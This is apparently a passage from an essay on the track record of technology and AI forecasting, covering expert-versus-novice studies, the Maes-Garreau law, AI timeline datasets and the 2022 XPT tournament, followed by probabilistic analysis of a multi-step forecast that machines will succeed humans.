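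| | Non-experts | Experts | True average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that did declare weapons and 9 per cent to those that did not. For non-experts the figures were 52 and 13. Experts on border disputes did no better than anyone else. Averaging many people's forecasts helped on both subjects, most of all at 25 years.

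These are good results for people who spent about a minute on each country, but they depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons in the period. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The machines in the succession forecast would change much faster than national borders do.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to score. The nuclear experts thought a nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did, and they got better scores because none happened. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). Anyone who dismisses the succession forecast will likewise look accurate until it comes true, if it ever does.

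### What the better forecasts have in common

Steady, measured trends make forecasting easier. Albright's judges marked about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communication as correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributed this mainly to the sustained fall in the cost of the underlying technology. This supports Moravec's decision to start from the price of computing.

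But a trend can stop. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler noted that the fastest human travel had gone from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 in orbit, and he expected such change to continue. People have barely gone faster since. A trend can also continue without having the expected effect. In 1998 Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but homes got mobile phones and broadband instead.

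A precise claim is more likely to be wrong than a vague one, but a forecaster can learn from it. Luu found that the good forecasters studied their mistakes, and Yegge thought Luu had graded him too generously. The futurists tended to count their correct predictions and move on to new ones. Moravec did better than most in this respect because he published an account of how his estimates had changed.

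Knowing the field also helps. In the 1990s, Microsoft executives wrote in internal memos that the web browser could become a more important platform than Windows, and they explained how. Luu thinks such people do well because they understand how the parts of a technology affect one another. But insiders can still be wrong. Steve Ballmer, a later Microsoft chief executive, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market. Experts were also no better than non-experts at forecasting changes to borders, perhaps because these often depend on a few leaders' decisions.

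According to *Futurism's Track Record*, futurists have been much better at judging what will be technically possible than at judging when it will happen or how it will change society. This is an impression rather than the result of a systematic survey, but Moravec's record fits it well.

### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment they could still live to see it. He named this the Maes-Garreau law. If it held strictly and everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would predict human-level AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old in ten.

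Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted was only −0.017, so the strict version of the law, in which predictions depend on how long the forecaster has left to live, is wrong for AI. A weaker version, in which people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes, could still be true, because Armstrong and Sotala found that people most often predicted AI in 15 to 25 years, which most adults can expect to live to see.

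Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948. Moravec's first date was about 1984, when he would be 36, but he later moved it to 2040, when he would be over 90. That is beyond a normal lifetime, which is the opposite of what the law predicts. Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He hopes medicine will keep him alive much longer than that, so his dates fit the law on his own assumptions.

*AI timeline predictions* offers a more cynical explanation, which is that forecasters choose dates a few decades away because these are close enough for people to care about but far enough off that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. The data cannot show whether anyone had this motive.

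More seriously, people writing before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the same data. If one person in 1985 and another in 2010 both say "20 years", at least one must be wrong. Correct forecasts would have given shorter waits as the date approached.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* describes a mistake in that comparison. In the corrected data, researchers working on general AI are about as optimistic as futurists and more optimistic than the other forecasters. This may be because optimists choose to work on general AI. The collection predates modern language models, so it provides little evidence about more recent forecasts.

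### Where experts were too slow about AI

In more recent tests, skilled forecasters have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. They had to finish by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

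The institute scored the first questions in 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it actually did by the middle of that year.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

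The superforecasters' typical date for the Olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The four errors are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. Still, the experts did better on all four, as they had on nuclear weapons. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the early questions and their views about long-term risks, so we can't use these scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

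Individual sceptics have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do it already. Another reader reported in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had both solved one of the word puzzles discussed there on the first attempt.

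Forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have mostly been too optimistic over the same years, so whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on the subject. Adding ten years to every date to correct for past over-optimism would have improved forecasts about household robots but made those about mathematics worse.

### Multiplying the steps

The succession forecast depends on six premises all being true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is 5 per cent. For the forecast to have a 50 per cent chance, each premise would need a probability of 89 per cent.

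Readers can easily miss this in a well-told scenario, because extra details make a story more vivid but less likely. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that forecasts for the distant future involve so many of these conditions that they "read more like opinion polls".

Breaking a forecast into steps can also reveal a disagreement that isn't visible in the final number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people who both gave North Korea an 18 per cent chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. The first thought that the regime had a 20 per cent chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb. The second put the chance of survival at 90 per cent and the chance of a bomb, if the regime survived, at 20 per cent. News that the regime was secure should have alarmed the first person much more than the second.

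A defender of the succession forecast can reply that its steps are correlated. Suppose that there is an even chance that advanced machines are easy to build, in which case each step has a 90 per cent chance, and an even chance that they are hard to build, in which case each has 30 per cent. Someone who looks at any one step alone will give it 60 per cent. Multiplying six of these gives 5 per cent, but the right answer is

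½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 0.27,

which is more than five times as high. Each success is evidence that the machines are easy to build, so the chance of the next step rises from 60 per cent at the start to nearly 90 per cent by the sixth. The multiplication rule is still correct, but only with probabilities that take the earlier successes into account, and people often forget to raise them.

The number of steps is also a matter of choice, and a critic who divides an argument finely enough can make almost any conclusion look improbable. A sceptic could divide "machines can reproduce" into mining, refining, making parts, making chips and assembly. If the whole premise has an 80 per cent chance, the five parts need to average about 96 per cent each, and few people feel comfortable giving such high numbers. If they give each part 80 per cent instead, the probability of the premise falls to 33 per cent,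 although nobody has learned anything new.

A chain of premises also leaves out alternative routes. If two independent ways of building self-reproducing machines each have a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. The first two premises, on the price of computing and the power of the brain, mainly affect the date. Without them the chain has four steps, and its probability is 41 per cent if each step has a probability of 80 per cent, or 13 per cent if each has a probability of 60 per cent.

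### Adding the delays

Even if every step succeeds, the uncertainty about the date grows with each one. Suppose six steps follow one another, each taking five years on average with a standard deviation of two years, for an expected total of 30 years. If the durations are independent, some long steps will offset some short ones, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √6, or 4.9 years, and the 95 per cent range is about 20 to 40 years. If a common cause, such as the level of funding, speeds up or slows down every step together, the standard deviation is 12 years and the range is about 6 to 54 years.

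Steps take less time in total when they overlap. If some engineers work on automated factories while others improve the software, the date depends only on the slower of the two.

Timing errors are also lopsided, because a step expected to take five years can finish at most five years early but can run decades late. Suppose each of the six steps takes five years, with a 10 per cent chance of a hold-up that adds another 30. The chance of at least one hold-up is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, and the chance of two or more, which would make the total wait at least 90 years, is 11 per cent. The most likely wait is still 30 years, but the average is 48.
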